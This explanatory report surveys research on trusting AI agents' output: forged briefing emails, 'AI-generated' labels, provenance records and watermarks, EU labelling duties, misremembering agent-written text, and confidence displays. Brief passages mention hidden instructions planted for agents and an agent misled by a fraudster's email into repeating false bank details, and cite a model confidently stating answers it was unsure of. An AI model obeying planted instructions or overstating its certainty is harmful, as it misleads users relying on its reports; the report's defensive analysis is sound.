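Suppose a fraudster sends Priya an imitation of the briefing, with the usual title and layout and a link to "confirm" a payment. Authentication can be very effective against this. According to Hu and Wang's list of domains, google.com already had a policy in 2017 of rejecting messages that fail authentication. A fake Google briefing that uses an exact google.com address should therefore never reach Priya if her mail service detects the forgery and follows the policy.

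A careful fraudster would use their own domain instead and copy only the agent's name. The email would pass DMARC for that domain, and Priya would have to notice the wrong address or the lack of a checkmark. The browser studies suggest that many people wouldn't notice. She might be more likely to notice wrong appointments, since a stranger is unlikely to know her schedule, or a second briefing in one morning. But the appointments could be right if the fraudster has seen her calendar, and the fake could be the only briefing she has received if the real one is late.

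Priya's mail service can identify the address her agent writes from, so it could flag any other sender who uses the agent's name. That would be more reliable than expecting her to check the address every morning.

Moving the briefing out of email would also help. Google's Daily Brief appears in the Gemini app, where a stranger can't simply send Priya an imitation. If she gets her briefings only there, she can distrust any that arrive by email. But the false bank details would be no easier to spot, because an agent misled by the fraudster's email could repeat them in the app too.

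## What an "AI-generated" label does to belief

Sender authentication can confirm that Priya's briefing came from her agent's address, but not who wrote the text. Labels for AI-made content are meant to provide that information. In most experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowers belief slightly or not at all. When it does lower belief, it tends to do so for true and false statements alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

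Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging strangers' headlines, posts and pictures. The same label would probably affect people's belief even less when the content comes from their own agent.

### Three things a label can mean

Suppose Priya's briefing contains the line "Marlow Roofing has changed banks", labeled "AI-generated". The label could mean only that AI was involved, which covers anything from tidying the sentence to inventing it. It could attribute the line to a particular tool, as Apple's "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" does, which helps if Priya knows how good the tool is. Or it could warn that the line may be wrong. Only the warning concerns whether Marlow has changed banks, since the other two meanings concern how the line was produced.

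*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about how media was made with labels about its potential to mislead. According to *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), the "AI-generated" label in that experiment lowered belief that the pictured events had happened by 0.14 standard deviations, and the "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. Every picture was manipulated, so more disbelief was always better. Most of what an agent writes is right, so more disbelief is not always better for its user.

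### Signed records, and why plain text loses them

Anyone can type "written by a person" under anything, so a label needs supporting evidence. Content Credentials are a way to attach that evidence to a file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

When a tool makes a picture, it writes a record of what it did, for example that an AI model generated the image. It signs the record together with a fingerprint of the file and adds a certificate identifying the signer. A program that opens the file can then detect whether anyone has changed the picture or the record. An editing tool that crops the picture can add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one, so the file carries its history.

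As with DKIM, a valid signature doesn't show that the content is true. A missing record means little, because screenshots don't include the record and many websites strip it from uploads.

Plain text is harder to label than a photograph, because a photo file has room for a record of its origin, while the title of a calendar event is just a string of characters. An agent could put the record in a separate field, but another calendar program might drop a field it doesn't recognise, and the record isn't copied when someone pastes the words into a message. A tool can also hide a record among the words as invisible characters. Mail software may remove these, and there is good reason for a security filter to do so, since attackers can hide instructions for agents in the same way.

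Another approach is a statistical watermark, in which the model favours certain words according to a secret rule. Suppose that half of all possible words are favoured at each point and the model picks one of them 70% of the time. A 200-word text would then contain about 140 favoured words, compared with 100 expected by chance. That is 5.7 standard deviations above chance, so a detector would almost certainly detect it. An eight-word calendar entry would contain five or six favoured words, but ordinary text of that length contains six or more about 14% of the time. Real entries are even harder to identify, because an agent can't replace "Thursday" with a favoured word. Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark in texts of any length.

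### Small effects on headlines and arguments

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with a total of 4,976 people. In the first, Americans rated how accurate 16 headlines were and how willing they were to share them. Half the headlines were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of each group. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered the average of the two ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labelling it as false lowered the average by 9.33 points.

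The AI label lowered accuracy ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and about as much for human-written headlines as for ChatGPT's. Without labels, participants could tell true headlines from false ones to some extent, rating the true ones 1.32 points higher for accuracy on a six-point scale, but the label did not make them any better at it.

The second experiment tested why the label lowers ratings by varying what participants were told it meant. Some read that "AI-generated" meant AI had polished a journalist's article, and others that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The label had no detectable effect on ratings in either group. It lowered ratings only when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they got no explanation. People who see the label without an explanation apparently assume that no human was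 involved.

The Debrief reported a more worrying result from an experiment with more than 400 participants, in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. Such labels would make people worse at telling true posts from false ones. Altay and Gilardi had about 12 times as many participants and did not find this effect, so their result deserves more weight, although people may judge science posts differently from news.

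Believing a headline is also different from being persuaded by an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author.

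The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people told that an AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, but their support moved about as much as that of people who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. However, Gallegos and colleagues had planned the study to detect a difference of three points, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on headlines.

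When a message explains its reasons, readers can weigh those reasons as well as who wrote it. Calendar entries and one-line briefing items are more like headlines, which give readers little to weigh except the author.

### Research summaries and LinkedIn posts

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one a model had edited, and one a model had written from the full paper. About half the participants were told which version they were reading, and the others had to guess. Those who guessed were right 35 times out of 98, about what chance would give, and recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts that a model had written.

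These are the average trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Version | Origin hidden | Origin disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |

When participants knew the origins and saw all three versions together, they chose the edited one 55% of the time. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself raises trust. That may be true, but the two columns come from different groups of about 35 people each, and the reported tests compare each average with zero, not with the other column. The safer reading is that disclosure did no visible harm and that readers who know the origin may prefer a mixture of human and machine work.

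Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) measured trust in unlabelled posts in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. Their 214 participants each rated four posts, three of which a model had reworked. The reworked posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale than the unaltered ones, a negligible difference. When asked afterwards which posts a person had written unaided, participants were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and undecided the rest of the time.

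One prompt told the model to fit the post to LinkedIn and add an idea that the author hadn't included. Readers trusted these posts 0.233 points more than posts the model had only refined. Most of the gain probably came from fitting the post to LinkedIn, which raised trust by 0.196 points without an added idea. The invented idea didn't reduce trust, since readers couldn't tell that the model had added it. An "AI-generated" label would have been equally accurate for a post with an invented idea and a post with better punctuation.

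### Distrust of the person who used AI

The largest effects in this literature are on trust in people who use AI. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) consistently found across 13 experiments that disclosing the use of AI lowers trust in the person who used it. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

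Glessmer (2025) describes an experiment in which students trusted a teacher less if the teacher admitted grading with AI than if the teacher mentioned a human assistant or said nothing. *AI transparency with customers*, a summary by the software vendor Datbot, reports that trust fell by 18% among investors judging an advertiser and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. Percentage falls on a rating scale depend on where the scale starts, so these results aren't directly comparable with the 2.66-point figure for headlines.

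Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference to the loss of trust, but trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to doubts about whether using AI was a legitimate way to do the job. Glessmer quotes them as saying that a person who discloses AI use can be trusted less than an AI doing the same task alone. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants also thought less of a creator they believed had used AI, but they judged the content no differently.

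This matters to Priya when her agent drafts a reply and the recipient finds out. It has little to do with whether she believes her own briefing, because no one has passed off the agent's work as their own.

### What happens to items without a label

When some items carry a label, readers may assume that the unlabelled ones are fine. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany, who saw 12 posts. Six had real pictures, and six had pictures that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, three of the six AI pictures were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

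On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. The "AI-generated" label lowered these ratings by 0.091 (0.27 standard deviations), while ratings of pictures without a label rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations). The rise was clearest for real pictures, where more belief is desirable. For unlabelled AI pictures, the rise was 0.011 and could have been due to chance.

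Even a small rise in belief in unlabelled fakes can do harm if labels are rare. If labelling lowers belief in each labelled picture by 0.091 and raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 0.019, it lowers total belief in fakes only when more than about 17% of them are labelled. This assumes that the rise stays the same however few labels there are, which is doubtful, since people might not notice a handful of labels.

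Other studies disagree about whether labelling only some content makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that it did, and that labels lowered belief in posts even when their claims were true. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of the effect on unlabelled content, and Altay and Gilardi found none in either of their experiments. The effect seems to be real but small for pictures, and it has not yet been shown for AI labels on text.

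### When the AI is the reader's own agent

In all these experiments, readers judged other people's content, and the "AI-generated" label gave them new information. Priya set up her agent, so she already knows that an AI writes the briefing. She presumably also assumes that the process is fully automated, the assumption that made Altay and Gilardi's participants wary. The label would also be on every item, so, like the agent's name and layout, it can't help her pick out the faulty one.

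A label that varies with risk could help. Suppose again that 20 of an agent's 1,000 artifacts are faulty, and that 15 of those faults are among the 300 artifacts that rely on email from outside. The numbers are invented, and a check costs $1 and finds 80% of faults, as before:

| Label | Artifacts | Faulty | Share faulty | Check if a fault would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | $62.50 |
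| "Taken from an outside email" | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | $25 |
| No outside email used | 700 | 5 | 0.7% | $175 |

With the source label, Priya can check a $50 item that came from outside and let a $100 item from her own notes go through. An "AI-generated" label would lead her to check the $100 item and let the $50 one go through. A "not checked" label could be just as useful as the source label, but only if the other items really are checked and Priya knows what the check involved. Comparing a date with the original email checks the agent's work, but not whether Dan really changed banks.

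An "AI-generated" label could still inform the user in one case, when human and AI writing are mixed. Joos and colleagues recount an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, in which suspicion of AI authorship lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. A calendar is such a mixture, and so is a document that the user and the agent have both edited, but a briefing is not. Some readers of a shared family calendar may not even know that an agent adds events.

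The argument for more specific labels is an inference, and none of these experiments tested its main steps. They didn't label work from participants' own agents, so they don't show that "AI-generated" would have no effect there. Schilke and Reimann found that knowing about AI use beforehand did not prevent the loss of trust, which is a reason for caution, although they studied trust in a person. The experiments also didn't test whether the label "taken from an outside email" would raise hits more than false alarms. Users might distrust everything from outside, including the real message about sports day.

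Readers may also ignore the wording. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that "Misleading" and "AI-generated" had practically the same effect, and suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful. But this was a weak test of wording, because the text under both labels stated that AI had generated the media. In Altay and Gilardi's study, where the two labels differed much more, "false" had over three times the effect of the AI label.

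The spillover onto unlabelled items could be more troublesome in a briefing than on Instagram. If the agent marks four lines as coming from outside and misses a fifth, Priya may assume the fifth is safe because it has no mark. An experiment could settle much of this by planting a few faults in briefings from an agent people have used for some weeks and comparing d′ under different labels.

### What European law requires

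Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain its duties, three of which might concern an agent:

- The provider, meaning the company that offers the system under its name, must design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.
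- The provider must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read.
- A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses the system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, must disclose deepfakes. It must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

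Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July, providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, while newer systems had to comply at once (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The December deadline has now passed. The maximum penalty for breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to emailexpert's *Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines with two weeks to run* (2026).

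The public-interest rule almost certainly doesn't cover text that an agent writes into one person's own mailbox, because nobody publishes it. A private user also isn't a deployer. The duty to reveal that an AI is involved does apply to agents. According to emailexpert, the guidelines give the example of an email from an AI agent to a person, which should carry a notice at the top. If the user set up the briefing, the provider could argue that the AI origin is obvious.

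The marking duty is the one most likely to apply to a private mailbox, because it covers whatever the system generates, published or not. It exempts standard editing assistance and output that doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A calendar entry that copies a date from an email might be exempt, but a reply written from scratch probably wouldn't be. This is an interpretation of the Article's general terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

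Even if the duty applies, it requires a machine-readable mark, which Priya won't see unless her mail program displays it. The Act's voluntary code of practice also covers text, but Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* notes that it calls for machine-readable marking "where technically feasible". Marking an eight-word calendar entry may rarely be feasible.

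## Forgetting which parts the agent wrote

A user who sets up an agent to write a morning briefing knows that the agent wrote it. In a document they both edit, the user has to remember who wrote each part, and people are often wrong about this after only a week. If they mistake the agent's passage for their own, they won't apply what they have learned about the agent's reliability.

Suppose Priya is planning an attic conversion in a document that her agent can edit. In March, the agent adds a figure of $18,000 for the building work, which it took from a web page of average prices. Priya later rewrites the sentence around the figure. In June, she applies for a loan based on that figure, believing she worked it out herself.

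### How people infer who wrote something

Source memory is memory for who or what produced an item, rather than for the item itself. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring* that memories don't normally come labeled with their origin, so people infer it from the details that come to mind. Memories of things they saw or heard tend to include more sights, sounds and places, while memories of things they thought up tend to include more traces of mental effort. Someone who remembers struggling over a sentence will probably conclude that they wrote it.

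This works less well when two sources are alike or when people weren't paying full attention, and both are likely with an agent. Its text can read much like the user's own, and accepting it takes so little effort that there may be little to remember. People may then go by what is plausible. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, they may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Priya may likewise decide that she wrote a passage in her planning document because she is usually its most plausible author.

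People more easily mistake somebody else's idea for their own after reworking it. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) asked students in groups of four to take turns suggesting ideas, such as new uses for a brick. Each student then imagined some of the ideas and wrote down ways to improve others. A week later, the students tried to list only the ideas they had suggested themselves.

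In the first experiment, 27 students wrongly claimed an average of about 1.4 ideas from each set they had improved, 0.5 from the set they had imagined and 0.3 from the set they had left alone. A second experiment gave a similar pattern. Perfect and Stark think this happens because improving an idea takes the same kind of effort as having one. It made no difference whether students improved the ideas for themselves or for an older person, so the mistake doesn't seem to come from the ideas becoming personal.

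People also credit their own ideas to others. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, found that people trying to list a partner's ideas often included their own, and did this more than they claimed the partner's ideas as their own. In an earlier experiment they describe, the pattern reversed for ideas that people had improved. So people are more likely to take credit for someone else's idea if they have reworked it.

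### The AI Memory Gap

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a chatbot. The participants were 184 adults in the United States and Britain, about three-quarters of whom used AI at least several times a week. Each came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. For about half of the ideas and half of the sentences, they used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They had to paste in its words, and the only edit they could make was to delete parts of them. They had to type the rest themselves.

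About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory.

These are the chances of a correct answer, as estimated by Zindulka and colleagues' statistical model:

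| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Over the whole test, participants were right on 65.8% of ideas and 72.8% of sentences. The figure for sentences is lower than any in the last column, perhaps because it counts forgotten sentences as mistakes.

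The study's headline result is that the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence than when the person did both. This doesn't mean 95% more errors. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds for all-human work = 0.924 / 0.076 ≈ 12.2

95% lower odds = 12.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.61

chance of being right = 0.61 / (1 + 0.61) ≈ 38%

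The chance of a mistake therefore rose from about 8% to 62%. When the chatbot instead wrote a sentence about the person's idea, the odds of a correct answer were 86% lower and the chance of a mistake was 36%.

People who had simply forgotten would have been right about half the time, so a score of 38% means something was leading them to the wrong answer. One likely cause is that the test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, and a person who recognises a sentence as their own may assume the idea was theirs too.

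This can't be the whole explanation, though. If participants had always given the same answer for the idea as for the sentence, they would have been right only about 20% of the time when the chatbot had written up their idea, but they were right 64% of the time. They seem to have been much better at recognising their own ideas in sentences the chatbot wrote than at recognising the chatbot's ideas in sentences they wrote themselves.

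Zindulka and colleagues also estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised, and guessed the rest. When participants guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences.

Participants' confidence barely reflected their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence about an idea's source at 85 for all-human work and 80 for chatbot ideas they had put into their own sentences, although their accuracy differed by 55 percentage points. For those chatbot ideas, confidence was almost unrelated to whether participants identified the source correctly.

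At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative, so someone who was right 70% of the time and overestimated by 12% would have guessed about 78%.

### The figure in Priya's plan

Priya's plan resembles the worst row of the table, because the agent supplied the figure and she wrote the sentence. That is some reason to expect her to think of the figure as her own, but the example assumes several things the experiment didn't test.

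The biggest difference is that participants worked with a chatbot. They asked it for help, read its suggestions and pasted one in, so they had some part in producing every sentence. Priya's agent added the figure while she was doing something else. If she had never touched the sentence, she would have no memory of writing it, and it might have looked unfamiliar.

But people can also think they remember work they never did. Participants said they remembered working on 39% of the new sentences about problems they had tackled, even though Zindulka and colleagues had put a proper name in each one to make it distinctive. Of everything in the experiment, these sentences most resemble text that an agent writes while its user is away. It isn't clear how many of these sentences participants would have credited to themselves alone. Zindulka and colleagues expect source memory to be worse when an AI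 makes decisions on its own, but they left testing this to future work.

Priya also waited three months instead of a week. Perfect and Stark report from earlier work that improving an idea has a stronger effect after a longer delay, so the extra time probably makes her mistake more likely. Nobody in either study had to remember where a number came from, and I don't know whether that is easier or harder than remembering where an idea came from.

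If Priya knew that the figure came from her agent, she would have good reason to check it, since an error could cost her thousands of dollars. But she thinks she worked it out herself, so she sees no need. If she instead mistook her own figure for the agent's, she would only check it unnecessarily.

### Records of who wrote what

Priya wouldn't have to rely on memory if the document recorded who wrote each part. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, an editor that does this, with OpenAI's GPT-4 in a panel beside the text. Anything the writer pastes from GPT-4 turns orange, and clicking it shows the prompt that produced it. The editor also shows a timeline of prompts and the percentage of the text that the AI wrote.

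Thirteen creative writers spent 20 minutes each on two stories, one with HaLLMark and one with a plain version. On average, AI-written text made up 3.48% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.66% of the others, although the writers sent about as many prompts with both. One writer said that keeping an eye on the coloured text and the percentage "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

That comment points to a weakness in HaLLMark. When a writer rewords part of an orange passage, HaLLMark removes the colour from that part and counts it as the writer's own. The writer can mark it green, for "AI-influenced", but only by hand. The AI's share may therefore have fallen partly because writers reworded its text rather than using fewer of its ideas. Zindulka and colleagues' participants also misremembered the source most often when an AI's idea was in a person's own words. In HaLLMark, Priya's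 $18,000 would stay orange while she rewrote the words around it, but would lose its colour if she rounded it to $20,000.

Ordinary document software such as Google Docs also keeps records, and NDTV reported that users can select a passage to see who recently edited it and when. Priya could use this to answer her question if the agent's edits appear under its own name, but edits it makes through her account may appear under hers. Signed provenance records are unlikely to help because they are easily lost from plain text.

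Suggestion mode lets the user see the agent's text before it becomes part of the document. Gemini can propose edits in Docs for the user to review and approve (Google, 2026). *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) describes a similar option in which Microsoft's Copilot turns on tracked changes. Reviewing an edit may help the user remember where it came from, but once they accept it, it looks like the rest of the document.

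*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) presents Reactant, a system that keeps more of the history. The author types a request beside the passage it concerns, and Reactant saves the request and the text before and after the agent's edit. The agent must also declare which new words replaced which old ones, so a reader can trace a phrase back through several rewordings. Reactant checks that these declarations fit the saved text, but not that the agent has matched the right words. It records manual edits only as changes from outside the system, so a reader could still be unable to trace a phrase back past Priya's own rewrite.

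There is very little evidence that people consult such records. In Hoque and colleagues' study, some writers watched the display, while at least one hid it when writing. The sessions were too short to show whether anyone would go back to it months later. Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for four months, partly to ask questions about a document's history. That is encouraging, but the designer's colleagues aren't typical users. Neither Google nor Hendrich gives figures on how carefully people review an agent's edits.

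I think the main problem is that people check who wrote something only when they are unsure. Zindulka and colleagues' participants were fairly confident even when they were wrong, so in Priya's position they would have had little reason to open the version history. If there were a mark beside the figure, she would see it even if she had no doubts. However, two of the writers who tried HaLLMark wanted to be able to turn off its colours because they could become distracting over time. Marking only the figures, dates and names that the agent supplied might be less annoying, but the marks would need to survive later edits.

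### When an agent takes its own text for the user's

Agents can make the same mistake as Priya. Suppose she asks her agent to prepare the loan application. It finds the figure in the plan and writes, "You budgeted $18,000 for the building work." The agent has mistaken its own estimate for her decision. Priya now sees the figure in two places, which makes it look more reliable, but both copies come from one web page of average prices.

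*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in the long-term memory of AI agents. Many systems store past conversations as plain summaries, which don't separate what someone said from what the model inferred. The paper's alternative, MEMIR, keeps the original words and requires every stored claim to point to the words that support it. On one set of questions about long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. The questions didn't cover documents that an agent had edited.

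A link to the supporting text wouldn't be enough in Priya's case, because her plan does contain the figure. The agent's record would also have to show who put the figure in the plan.

*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with the same user over a long period, has memory rules that would help keep an agent's guesses out of its memory. The rules forbid storing the assistant's own speculation or treating a question's assumptions as confirmed facts. If Priya asked, "Is $18,000 enough for the attic?", an agent following these rules wouldn't record $18,000 as her budget.

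Asking the agent whether it wrote the figure may not produce a reliable answer. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), researchers linked one language model's internal memory to another's and asked the receiving model whether it contained someone else's memory. One model, Qwen, answered yes 96.1% of the time when the linked memory came from another model, but also 93.9% of the time when it was a copy of Qwen's own. Recognising one's own writing in a document is a different task. Software that logs each edit as the agent makes it would avoid relying on the agent to recognise its work later.

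## Confidence statements, source links and the agent's own reports

When Priya's agent tells her that Marlow Roofing has changed banks, it could add how sure it is, where the claim came from, and what it did or didn't do, for example that it never opened an old invoice to compare account numbers. Each of these statements can be wrong even when the others are right. An agent can be very sure of a claim from a forged email, or it can link to the right email but report a comparison it never made.

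A source link is usually more useful than a confidence statement or the agent's own report, because the user can check the source directly. A confidence statement helps only if the agent expresses more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent's report of its actions is more reliable if it comes from a log that the agent can't edit.

### When a confidence score is worth having

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right:

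P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

Of all the items an agent marks "70% sure", for example, 70% should be right. A calibrated score can still be useless, for the same reason that a user's trust can be right on average and catch no faults. Here are two imaginary agents, both calibrated, that each produce 1,000 artifacts with 20 faults. The last column assumes, as before, that a check costs $1 and finds 80% of faults:

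| Agent | Stated confidence | Artifacts | Faulty | Check if a fault would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1,000 | 20 | $62.50 |
| B | 70% | 50 | 15 | $4.17 |
| B | 99.5% | 950 | 5 | $237.50 |

Agent A's score is the same on every artifact, while agent B's lower score picks out 50 artifacts that contain three-quarters of the faults.

Even agent B would mostly help Priya catch honest errors. An agent can be 99% sure it has read Dan's email correctly, and be right, even if the email is a fraud. A well-made forgery would probably end up among the 950 artifacts that Priya has least reason to check.

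Models also don't always express their uncertainty. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

### People follow confidence whether or not it is deserved

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, compared confidence statements that fitted the advice they came with and statements that didn't. The experiment gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from what looked like an AI system, with a statement that it was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles.

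On eight puzzles, the confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was the reverse, and on the remaining five it was moderate. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where confidence matched the correctness of the advice and by 2 points on those where it was reversed.

Fregosi and colleagues call these conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but the contrast is more extreme than those words suggest. Even a calibrated agent is wrong about some of the things it is confident about. In the study, the agent's confidence was always a reliable hint on eight puzzles and always a misleading one on seven, while a real agent would fall somewhere in between. The two conditions also used different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

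The more important finding for agents is that people followed the stated confidence even though it was hardly better than chance, pointing the right way on eight puzzles and the wrong way on seven. Wrong advice was more likely to make people abandon a correct answer if it came with high confidence (0.46 against 0.14 on the researchers' measure of automation bias). People who started with a wrong answer were also much more likely to reject correct advice if it came with low confidence. Users will therefore believe an agent too often if it sounds sure of everything, and will reject its good work if it hedges everything.

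The scripted system was wrong half the time, far more often than a usable agent would be, and participants used it only once. Someone who has used an agent for months might learn to discount its confidence statements, although errors may be too rare for them to learn much.

Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that phrases such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to verify an answer. They studied this in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and report positive effects on user experience. People who checked an answer by reading the agent's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked the information sources, but found the process more seamless.

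The lower trust doesn't mean that explanations made people suitably cautious. People who opened the sources may have trusted the answers more because the sources supported the answers.

### "Confident" can sound like "checked"

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users about what they took an AI system's confidence to mean. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

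One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." This reading is the most dangerous one for Priya. If her briefing marks the change of bank "high confidence" only because the email was easy to read, she may think her agent has contacted the firm to verify it.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American users of AI. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer was to water the snake plant every day, and another was five times the usual starting dose of the drug. The answer appeared either alone or with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or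 doubt.

The type of indicator made little difference to first impressions. Simple confidence labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages did, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. No other differences in trust between indicators were significant, and no indicator was reliably better or worse than having no indicator at all.

Whether the stated confidence was high or low had a clearer effect. Among people who saw a confidence statement, those who saw a high one rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low one. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were correct. Even so, the levels affected ratings about as much as correctness did, since correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62.

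The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. The differences between indicators disappeared, and participants trusted correct answers more than incorrect ones by nearly two standard deviations. This doesn't show that confidence displays are harmless, because people who know an answer is wrong no longer need a label estimating how likely it is to be right. Users of an agent seldom learn that an answer is wrong before they act, so often only the small effect measured before the reveal applies to them.

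Trust fell more after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence, no doubt partly because it had started higher. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards understating confidence, since people resent a confident mistake more than an overcautious right answer. But Fregosi and colleagues found that people ignored correct advice when it came with low confidence. If an agent is right 98% of the time, understating its confidence could lead users to do a lot of unnecessary checking.

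### Where a claim came from

A source link makes it easier for users to check a claim themselves instead of taking the agent's word for it. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 users, reviewing the sources was among the most common ways to verify an answer, while asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common. Interviewees particularly liked short excerpts that showed which words supported a claim, but said they skipped sources when in a hurry.

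Links can reassure people who never open them. One interviewee said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The source icons in the experiment led to more trust than percentages did, although participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources.

A source link can also lead to a passage that isn't enough to support the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models to answer questions about documents and then name the sentences that supported each answer. They then put the same question to a model with only those sentences to read. The answer stayed the same in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models, and current ones may well do better.

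Lin and colleagues address this with a program that searches for a passage that does pass this test, then removes sentences until removing any one more would change the answer. The remaining text is short enough to read and sufficient to produce the answer, although the answer can still be wrong. If an agent reads "Thursday" as "Friday", it may make the same mistake with the shorter passage, but a parent who sees the passage beside the calendar event can spot the error at a glance.

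### Less trust, but no more editing

Even detailed sourcing may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that splits a model's answer into claims and matches each one to evidence in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows relevant claims that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used it to edit a model's draft about missions to Mars. They edited another draft with an ordinary interface that showed the original passage when they clicked a citation.

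Participants' trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015).

*Behaviour.* The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / length of the longer version)

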